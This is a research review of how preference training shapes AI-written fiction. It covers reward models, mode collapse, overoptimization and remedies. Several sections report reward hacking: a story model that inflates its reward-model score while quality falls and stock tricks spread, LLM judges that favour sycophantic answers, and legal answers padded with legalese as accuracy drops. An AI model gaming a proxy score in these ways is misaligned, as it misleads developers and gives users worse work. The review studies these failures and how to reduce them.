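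The researchers then had the criteria model and the full model rank AI-generated responses along with human ones. Three open language models wrote 18 responses to each prompt under six sets of instructions, such as to write casually or to be literary and ambitious. On average, the full model ranked the criteria model's top choice at about the 60th percentile, and the criteria model ranked the full model's top choice at about the 70th, compared with about the 50th for a random pick.

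Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue, with perfect scores for rising tension and payoff. The full model's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue, in which the narrator remembers a child murdered by her own mother. Each model ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

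The bias toward dialogue also shows up in the human stories. Dialogue made up at least a quarter of the text in 56% of the unpopular stories that the criteria model had overrated, compared with 28% of similar unpopular stories that both models had judged correctly. A language model trained on such criteria might learn to fill its stories with dialogue, whether or not readers wanted it.

Spangher and colleagues' explanation for the difference between the 60th and 70th percentiles is plausible but incomplete. They point out that the full model can detect most of what the criteria describe, while the criteria model can't detect the rest of what the full model has learned. But if both sets of scores followed ordinary bell curves, the two percentiles would depend only on the correlation between the scores, so they would be equal however much more the full model had learned. The difference must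 come partly from the shape of the score distributions, for instance if one model gives many stories nearly the same high score.

The researchers didn't ask readers to judge the generated stories, so the experiment can't show which scorer chose better ones. They also didn't train a language model against either scorer. They cite a theorem that optimizing an objective that omits something people value can leave people worse off than not optimizing, but choosing from 18 finished drafts applies far less optimization pressure than reward training would.

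### Do people act on the reasons they give?

No expert wrote a rubric for these experiments, so they leave open whether people could explain their own standards. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked nine experts to explain theirs. The experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, had already scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They later described their professional background, explained how they assigned scores and gave reasons for their scores on some examples.

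The researchers then used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters, to try to make Llama 3.1 8B predict each expert's scores. Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. When they also added the experts' reasons for particular scores, accuracy was again lower for seven experts than with background information alone.

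The pattern is striking, but most of the changes were tiny. The reported percentages fit tests of 43 to 148 scores per expert. If so, the criteria reduced the number of correct predictions by at most three for each of six experts, and by about eight out of 60 for the seventh. If criteria made no difference and each change were equally likely to be up or down, at least seven of eight changes would go the same way about 7% of the time. Model editing was also designed mainly to update facts, so it may be a poor way to teach a model a set of standards. A stronger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

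Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts' written criteria may also be later rationalizations, rather than the standards the experts used for the original scores. When some of the experts rescored proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, though none moved by more than one point.

In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory about why anyone would act that way, rather than by observing their own thinking. In one experiment they described, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. In several of their studies, people who had only heard about a situation guessed much the same reasons that participants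 gave.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described a different limit on what people can say. He summed up tacit knowledge as "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually can't explain how. On this view, an editor's stated criteria may be sincere and correct, but they cover only part of what the editor knows.

If Polanyi is right about an editor, a rubric based on the editor's criteria will be incomplete, and examples of the editor's choices can supply some of what is missing. If the editor is more like the shoppers, the rubric may contain criteria that never influenced the choices, and training on it will make a model worse at predicting those choices. But training on choices can also go wrong. A reward model trained on the shoppers' choices would learn to score whatever was on the right more highly, and most of the shoppers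 would probably have rejected that as a reason. Their stated reasons might be a better guide to what they wanted than their choices were.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by collecting an editor's criteria before the editor judges a set of stories, then comparing how well those criteria and a colleague's predict the judgments. If the editor's own criteria predicted the judgments no better than the colleague's, they would probably reflect what editors in general believe about good writing, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. If they did better than the colleague's but worse than a model trained on the editor's past choices, that would fit Polanyi's account.

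People can disagree about how to apply even accurate criteria. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when applying the same written code to identical conditions. Reviewing one another's work made the inspectors more consistent, but adding more rules did not.

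## Why training on preferences makes stories alike

A language model trained to score well under a reward model or a rubric may write stories that are acceptable individually but far too similar to each other, a problem known as mode collapse. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024), an early report of the problem, compared 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models. The newest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, kept using names such as Amara and Rachel, whatever kind of author the prompt asked it to imitate.

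### Elias the lighthouse keeper

The repetition is easy to see in more recent models. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending five versions of the request "Write a story" a thousand times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini and a small OLMo model. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. The words were the names Elias, Mara and Elara, seven occupations such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2%. More than half of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

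These words are rare in human fiction. "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, but 2,428 times per million in the generated stories, about 900 times as often. Rates in amateur stories on Reddit are similar to those in the novels.

OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search it for the source of the words. The 11 words were rare in the web text used for the model's initial training but more common in the stories used for post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In the first of these stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, and 3.0% of the stories in that data contained one of the words. The share was 8.0% in the preference data for direct preference optimization and 10.9% in the data for the final stage, reinforcement learning.

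The researchers therefore point to preference data as the likely source, but their evidence is limited. Fewer than 4% of all the post-training stories contained any of the 11 words, and Hamilton and Mimno acknowledge that this can't explain why the words dominate the output. Something in training must have amplified them. They suggest that alignment may favor the tamest stories, since much of the other fiction in the data involves copyrighted characters or adult content, but they didn't test this. They also counted the words only in the accepted text of each preference pair. If the rejected texts mentioned lighthouses just as often, the preferences weren't rewarding lighthouses.

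Character names show how hard the habit is to remove. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories in four languages with 20 models, mostly from prompts that supplied five pictograms to work into the plot. Their main measure is the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name:

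collision probability = Σ c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of characters and c is the number with a particular name. If four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six all have different names, the probability is 12/90, or 13%. With ordinary prompts the models averaged 7.3%, and a model's most common name typically went to more than a fifth of its characters. In French the most common name was Léo, which accounted for 16.6% of generated characters but 0.7% of births.

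Asking the models to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Giving each model a list of its 20 favorite names to avoid cut the collision probability to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition came from new favorites. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3, which had seldom named its characters before, named 78 of them Zorvath when given the list. The models also invented more names, so the share of English names found in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

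### How alike are different models?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that readers can't get variety by switching models, because different models converge on the same ideas. They had 25 models each write 50 answers to 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the answers on a scale where 1 means identical. One model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. For answers from two different models, the average was between 0.71 and 0.82.

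Those numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers to the same request ought to be. As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to different requests, which was only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will easily exceed that. They instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found a median similarity of about 0.7, with between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeding 0.8. In the original study, at least 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, so the models do converge, but much less than Jiang and colleagues' baseline implied. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* calls that baseline only a reference for the scale.

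The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. The correction makes the answers look more concentrated. However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

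*Artificial Hivemind* also compared people's ratings of answers, averaged over 25 raters per answer, with scores from reward models, LLM judges and ordinary language models. The models' scores correlated less with the human ratings when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. This is partly a statistical effect, since any scorer's correlation with human ratings tends to fall when the ratings barely differ. But a reward model may still give different scores to two stories that people like equally, and training will then favor the higher-scoring one.

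### A small taste for the familiar

One explanation for the narrowing is that human raters slightly prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily processed statements as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

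r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

The first term is the text's real merit. The second is higher for texts that the reference model is more likely to write, which serves as a measure of how typical they are. The number α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal trained model gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

For texts of equal merit, the last factor is the same and drops out. What remains is the reference model's own probability raised to a power greater than one, which makes likely texts likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose the reference model chooses among three equally good openings with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum of 0.46 gives the second row of this table:

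| α/β | Most typical opening | Second opening | Least typical opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

The bias works as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most where many answers are about equally good, as with stories.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality, and both were clearly above zero.

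These estimates support the theory less than they appear to. Two equally correct answers may still differ in quality, and the more typical one may be clearer. The researchers also measured typicality as log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For an answer of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the per-token scale corresponds to 0.0057 on the whole-text scale. With β at 0.1, the exponent would be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 that comes from inserting 0.57 directly. The derivation shows the direction of the bias, but the data don't show that the bias is strong enough to account for most of the collapse.

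### Why an unbiased score also narrows the output

Training can make stories alike even when the reward model doesn't favor familiar ones. Suppose the reference model writes ten stories equally often, and one scores 0.1 points higher than each of the others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, readers would choose it over any of the others only 52.5% of the time. But with β at 0.02, the formula multiplies its probability relative to each of the others by e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148. Its share of the output rises from 10% to 148 / (148 + 9), or about 94%. With β at 0.1, its share would be 23%.

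The 0.1 points needn't reflect a real difference in quality. A reward model's scores always contain some error, and an error of 0.1 in one story's favor has the same effect as a real difference of that size. When many stories are nearly tied, one may come to dominate by luck.

The concentration comes from the training goal itself, not from a flaw in how it is pursued. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue this for common settings, including a weak penalty for departing from the reference model. They add that when answers all earn the same reward, the training goal preserves the reference model's proportions, so a good story that the reference model writes once in a thousand attempts stays that rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes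 the collapse to maximizing the average score, which the penalty only counteracts.

The average score also doesn't measure variety. A hundred different stories that each score 3 have the same average as a hundred copies of one of them. Originality depends on what else exists. The first story about a lighthouse keeper named Elias might have been original, but the ten-thousandth can't be. If the two are identical, a reward model that sees only the prompt and the story must give them the same score.

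Better raters wouldn't stop a model's stories from becoming alike. A rater who compares two openings doesn't see the thousands of others the model has written or will write later, so choosing the one set in a lighthouse may be reasonable every time. The penalty for diverging from the reference model preserves some variety, but it treats a move toward something new the same as a move toward a cliché. To reward originality, developers have to score stories in groups or give the scorer the model's earlier stories.

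### Other sources of sameness

Preference training doesn't fully explain why stories become alike, because in two model families they lost variety before it began. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed OLMo-2 and Zephyr, both with about 7 billion parameters, through each stage of training. They had every version write very short stories for ten prompts, then measured how predictable the stories were to a base model from the other family. Stories from Zephyr's trained versions were 24% to 25% less surprising per token than those from its base model, and for OLMo-2 the drop was 7% to 9%. In both families, almost all of the drop came with supervised fine-tuning, before the models had seen any preference pairs.

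Preference training had a subtler effect: stories written after it were more predictable to each family's final model than stories written after fine-tuning alone, but not to the other family's base model. It may have made the writing more distinctive of its own family without making it more predictable in general.

In the same study, Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether training makes models favor predictable prose by having every version judge pairs of stories from the other family. When asked which story was better, no trained version's preference for the more predictable one exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because the test used only ten prompts, but the researchers put the upper limit on the shift at about 2.7 points for an average pair and 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

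This counts against the idea that a model learns typicality bias as a general taste that it applies everywhere. It is weaker evidence about the raters, because a prompted judge isn't a reward model fitted to human choices, and a model could learn to write typical stories without learning to prefer them when asked. Both model families are also small and old by late-2026 standards.

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's stories because the example answers are much less varied than the web. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had a language model label each story's location, genre, main character's name and five other attributes, then measured how much the labels varied. Larger base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among the versions trained to follow instructions, larger models generally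 wrote less varied stories. When the researchers fine-tuned models themselves, adding more examples reduced variety further. They attribute these declines to larger models and longer training fitting a narrow set of examples more closely.

Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the variety of model and human responses using a collision probability like the one for character names. On programming problems, four small models started with 0.74 to 1.64 times the repetition of human solutions, so some were too varied and others too repetitive. Training on more human solutions moved them toward the human level from both directions. The same happened with survey answers, where three of the four models had started at 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level.

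They also prove a limit on how far a model can miss:

|C(human) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

C is the collision probability, and KL measures how poorly the model matches the human distribution. As the match becomes perfect, the difference in variety between the two must shrink to zero.

This fits the finding that extra examples made stories less varied. In both experiments, the models moved toward the variety of their training data, which was broad for human code and narrow for the example answers. Fine-tuning on enough varied human fiction should therefore produce varied fiction, though Skobelev and colleagues tested only code, surveys and artificial languages. Extra data can't do the same for preference training, because even with unlimited preference pairs, the formula for the optimal model would still give 94% of the output to an option preferred 52.5% of the time.

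Formatting may also play a part. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the templates that mark whose turn it is in a chat make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even when the model samples words with a lot of randomness.

### Getting variety back

The easiest remedy is to change the request. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several responses, for example five stories, together with the probability of each. They reason that a collapsed model asked for one joke gives its most likely joke, but when asked for several jokes with probabilities, it gives something closer to the range it learned in its initial training. In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. It recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and more capable models gained more.

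It is less clear that the probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with asking only for many answers. On questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the correct answers within 100 attempts when asked plainly, and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. The method seems to do little for small models. *Sample What You Say* (2026) reports that it removed 12% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's error in matching a target distribution, while additional training removed 36%. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for stories it would give less than a 10% probability, and the results were no less predictable than usual. They suspect that the model used melodramatic elements, such as apocalypses and hidden rooms, because it confused melodrama with originality.

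Rewording the prompt can also help. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most language models would choose. Among the answers that could be classified, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

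None of these prompts gives the model a memory of its earlier stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues add one in a method they call speculative naming. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names, then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A separate program keeps a running count of names from earlier stories and picks a set without overused ones. The full method cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, a 95% reduction. Without the count, the placeholders and proposals cut repetition by 89%.

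The procedure uses about 3.3 times as much text as an ordinary request, and it changes only the names, so a story about a lighthouse keeper is still about a lighthouse keeper. In a small blind comparison, three readers (one of them an author of the paper) preferred the new names in six of the eight pairs where a majority had a preference. That is too few pairs to show that readers like the new names better.

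Asking a judge to reward creativity directly can go badly wrong. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked their judges which of two texts was more creative, the fine-tuned version of Zephyr chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time, though before fine-tuning it had chosen the real story 88% of the time. Scrambled text is unusual, but training a writing model on that judge's choices would probably produce variety that no reader wanted.

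During initial training, Springer and colleagues put a short description before each document, listing things like its topic and the people in it, so the model learns to write the description first and then the document. During fine-tuning, the model sees descriptions of the example answers but isn't trained to write those descriptions. It learns how a helpful answer should read while keeping the much broader range of subjects it learned in initial training. When someone asks for a story, it first writes a description and then a story to match.

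Models trained this way lost about a sixth as much diversity as models with standard fine-tuning. On stories, a model with 2.5 billion parameters closed roughly 85% of the diversity gap between standard fine-tuning and the base model. The main drawback is that developers have to annotate the data before initial training, so the method can't repair an existing model. The experiments tested only supervised fine-tuning, and later reward training could narrow the output again.

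Developers can also change what the reward training aims for. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes several ways to do this, such as selecting good but rare responses for the preference pairs, giving unusual answers more weight, and adding novelty and surprise to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues instead rescale the rewards so that the optimal model gives substantial probability to every kind of high-scoring answer. They report more diverse output from language models without a loss of quality.

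*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability that the model produces it, so that rare successes count for more. The model should then produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If nine stories each have a reward of 1.0 and a tenth has 1.1, the tenth gets 1.1/10.1, or about 11%, of the output, whereas the standard method could give it 94%.

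Preference pairs determine only the differences between reward scores. If the same ten stories had scores of 0 and 0.1 instead of 1.0 and 1.1, the difference would be unchanged, but the tenth story would get all of the output. Developers would therefore first have to decide what a score of zero means.

### From one model to many writers

Mode collapse is a property of one model, while homogenization is the growing similarity of texts across many writers. Either can happen without the other. A novelist who sets every book in a lighthouse repeats herself, but readers can turn to other novelists. If a thousand people each ask an AI for one story idea and all get a lighthouse, none of them has repeated themselves and each may be happy with the idea, but their stories will be alike.

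In a 2024 experiment published in *Science Advances*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who could get ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but that were more similar to one another than stories written without help. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though the collection became less varied.

Experiments on other kinds of writing found something similar. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison in which people using ChatGPT produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people using another creativity tool, but their ideas were less distinct from one another's. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became less diverse when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. Essays written with GPT-3, which had no such training, showed no significant loss of diversity. This is some of the best evidence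 that a model's lack of variety carries over into the writing of people who use it, though the two models also differed in other ways.

AI suggestions don't always make people's ideas more alike. In a large experiment published in 2025, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed people a mixture of ideas from ChatGPT and from earlier participants, then asked for an idea of their own. Seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more diverse but didn't change individual creativity. The group's ideas may have become more diverse because participants saw examples they could choose to avoid, rather than accepting help with a draft.

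How much writers put in the request probably matters too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that the share of near-duplicate stories rose from 38% to 71% when they left out the five pictograms. Someone who supplies a setting, a conflict and two characters gives the model fewer chances to repeat its usual choices. Choosing a different model may help less, at least for a short request. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled answers from 43 models, and nine in ten of those answers compared time to a river.

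## How models learn to please the scorer instead of the reader

Overoptimization makes individual stories worse while their scores keep rising. Repetition does less direct damage, since a reader may enjoy one story about a lighthouse keeper and object only to the fortieth. Overoptimization usually starts when a reward model gives credit for some feature, such as length or a striking simile, because texts with that feature tended to win in its training data. The language model then produces the feature more often, because drafts with it score higher. Eventually it uses the feature where nothing in the story calls for it, and the feature stops being a sign of quality.

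### How a useful clue stops working

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains an example small enough to check by hand. A language model has three possible outputs, which can stand for three stories: a good one with a quality of 0.9, a fair one with 0.6 and a flashy one with 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% quality and 40% flashiness, which comes to 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before training, the flashy story makes up only 2% of the output, so the scores look reliable, and their correlation with quality is 0.88. Putting them into the formula for the optimal model gives:

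| Training | Good story | Fair story | Flashy story | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Light training improves quality because it mostly replaces fair stories with good ones. Once the fair stories are gone, the model can raise its average score only by producing the flashy story more often, and quality ends up lower than before training.

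Experiments have produced the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judges. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, true reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model, then declined. Doubling the early improvement therefore took about four times the divergence. Researchers have since found a similar curve for methods like direct preference optimization.

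Training on an imperfect score doesn't always reduce quality, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the result depends on whether the score's errors favor something that training can produce more of.

### Features that reward models overvalue

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such errors in chatbot answers. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). For each feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite and an original, keeps other effects of rewriting from distorting the test. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

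The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, while people chose it 34% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with people's 21%, so they were roughly neutral on jargon, which people tended to avoid. Some of their preferences matched people's quite well. They chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, and the human judges did so about as often. The LLM judges had a different weakness. They chose the more sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

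The researchers traced part of the problem to the training data shared by all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. Yet in the test pairs, where jargon was the main difference, people usually rejected the answer with jargon. A plausible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers tends to come with expertise, which people value, and that the reward models learned to credit the jargon.

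Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these features deliberately added. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and nearly all of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness. Their scores on a general benchmark barely changed. This fix is easy to apply, but someone has to identify the feature first.

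Training can multiply features like these while making answers much less accurate. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning made a model's legal answers 86 words longer on average and added citations and legalese, but its accuracy on 320 test cases fell by 43 percentage points. The trained model got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected only four of its earlier errors.

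### A story model trained on Reddit votes

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment with fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026). They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to score well under LitBench's reward model. Training ran for 200 steps, each using 32 prompts with 16 stories per prompt.

The reward model's scores rose throughout training, but scores on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the model's pre-story reasoning that mentioned r/WritingPrompts also grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored that reasoning.

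A language model, GLM 5.2, graded the benchmark, so the fall from 58.9 to 54.8 isn't direct evidence about readers. But the spread of "galactic" doesn't depend on a judge. It also shows that a good accuracy score guarantees little, since this reward model was among the best available at predicting that community's choices.

In a parallel run, GLM 5.2 read samples of the drafts during training and listed bad habits that the reward model seemed to favor, including circular dialogue that sounds profound, sentimental epilogues that go on too long, plots that escalate to a cosmic scale, and skeptics who convert instantly.

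### The eyeball kick

Human critics had already complained about empty profundity in AI fiction. In 2025 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "Hydrogen Jukeboxes," a post about stories by DeepSeek's R1 model and by an experimental OpenAI model trained to write fiction. Nostalgebraist used the poet Allen Ginsberg's term "eyeball kick" for the flashy, attention-grabbing phrases that the stories overused. In one story, a jar of laughter shatters and the sound pools on the floorboards like amber. Many of these phrases attach something abstract, like grief, to something you can touch.

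Another example comes from the essay *AI can't write good fiction*, whose writer asked R1 for a story that might get into SmokeLong, a magazine of very short fiction. The story opens with a woman finding her shadow coiled under the kitchen table "like a serpent made of smoke". A commenter on the essay objected that the test was unfair, since people need to look at examples, discard ideas and revise to write good stories. That objection is reasonable if the question is how well R1 could write, but it doesn't explain why R1's unrevised drafts rely on the same few tricks.

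In *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes*, Scott Alexander (2026) built a general theory of taste on this post. He defines bad taste as overusing tricks that even a poor artist can manage and that impress inexperienced audiences, until people who know the form well get tired of them. Good taste means holding back on such tricks so that people can notice subtler patterns. His examples include children's posters, which pack in rainbows, sparkles and smiling animals because each reliably pleases a toddler. He also cites a Kenyan writer's account of school essay exams, in which students learned to open with a proverb and never to write "walked" when they could write "strode purposefully". Like the models, these students were under pressure to impress a grader and had limited means of doing so.

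Alexander's explanation of how the AI models acquired their tricks is a guess. Alexander writes that both were "likely" trained through RLHF, with ratings from people who had little training. Neither company has published the preference data behind its model's prose, and the raters may have been language models, which developers often use to label pairs. Alexander also blames limited capacity and calls R1 a small model, but its 671 billion parameters made it large for an openly released model in early 2025.

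Experiments with published methods give the guess mixed support. Baldo and colleagues' story model learned from the votes of ordinary forum users and did pick up pseudo-profound dialogue. But an LLM judge's scores can have the same weakness that Alexander attributes to inexperienced readers. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to write long stories using an LLM judge's scores on a detailed rubric. Models optimized for the rubric's positive qualities, which included a distinctive voice and emotional richness, wrote "systematically purple prose", so the researchers added a penalty for overwrought language.

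Alexander doesn't conclude that everyone should defer to experts. If critics rule out every easy trick for pleasing people, and then every moderately difficult one, only a few geniuses can make anything good and only a few connoisseurs can enjoy it. A superintelligence might find even the finest human art crude and admire only spheres whose texture varies too subtly for people to notice. Alexander sees no reason for people to give up the art they love for the spheres, and asks why a human expert's boredom should count for more than the superintelligence's. The best reply is that refined taste brings greater pleasure, but the delight Alexander's small daughter takes in a song called "Choo Choo Train" makes Alexander doubt it.

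### Why a trick can win each comparison and spoil the hundredth story

Suppose a rater compares two sentences from stories about a widower clearing out a wardrobe:

A: "He folded the blue coat and put it in the bag for the charity shop."

B: "He folded the blue coat, and the silence folded with it."

The rater chooses B, which is defensible. If 60% of raters agree, B's advantage is worth about 0.41 points under the Bradley–Terry model. With β at 0.1, the optimal model multiplies the odds of using the trick by about 58. If the reference model used it in one story out of 20, the trained model will use it in three out of four.

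Someone who reads many of these stories will then find "She locked the bakery, and the summer locked behind her", followed by "He parked the van, and his anger parked beside him". By the hundredth story the trick is grating, even though each choice may have been reasonable for a rater who saw only two texts, as with the lighthouses.

Reinforcement learning also gives a model little reason to drop a trick that has spread this far. The common method in these experiments rewards a draft for scoring above the average of other drafts for the same prompt. When all the drafts use the trick, it gives none of them an advantage, but a draft that left it out would still lose points.

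This partly answers Alexander's doubt about experts. An editor who has read thousands of submissions has, in effect, already read the other 99 stories. If the editor's dislike of the trick comes from that experience, it predicts how an ordinary reader will feel after using the same AI system for a year, so a developer has good reason to take it seriously. The editor's boredom matters much less to someone who wants a single poem for a wedding.

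Researchers could test this by having ordinary readers judge pairs of stories before and after reading 50 stories by the same model. If the readers' choices moved toward the experts', part of expert taste would come from long exposure. If the readers still liked the tricks as much as before, the experts' dislike would need another explanation, such as their training in writing programs.

### Training on better signals

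One remedy is to learn from people with more experience. *Rewarding Creativity* describes a generative reward model trained partly on professional screenwriters' choices within more than 4,000 pairs of stories. The training data also included reasons that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for some of these choices, and pairs on which several language models agreed. The reward model matched screenwriters' choices on 68.3% of 500 other pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54.1% for a numerical reward model.

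The researchers then used the reward model to train a story model with 72 billion parameters. A draft earned +1 if the reward model preferred it to a randomly chosen draft for the same prompt, and −1 if not. Human annotators compared the results with other models' stories on 300 new prompts:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
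| Standard training with a numerical reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

These are good results, and they come from people, not the reward model used in training. But the paper doesn't describe the annotators' expertise, so it is unclear how closely they resembled the screenwriters. It is also unclear how much the screenwriters contributed to the reward model, because an appendix describes the training preferences as machine-made. The annotators also compared stories in pairs, and a story can win that kind of comparison with an overused trick.

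Edits by skilled writers are a promising alternative to choices between drafts because they show what a writer would change. An editor can delete a simile they dislike, while a rater can't express that dislike by choosing between two drafts that both contain it. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) built reward models from 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited and scored from 1 to 10 before and after. The best model learned to score the edited versions higher, and the score it gave rose by a median of 0.2 with each additional edit.

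To test the reward model, the researchers had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 draft 100 passages of fiction, nonfiction and marketing. Models trained on the same edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers then ranked the original draft, a random revision and the reward model's pick. The pick had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the draft. The writers agreed with the reward model's ordering 66% of the time. Individual writers agreed with it more often when the scores were further apart, from 55% of the time when two scores differed by half a point or less to 80% when they differed by more than three points.

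The judges closely resembled the people whose edits trained the reward model. The researchers recruited the judges through leading MFA programs, and MFA students had made the edits. The result shows that the reward model learned something about this group's taste, but other readers might not agree with it. The same model did no better than chance on StoryRMB.

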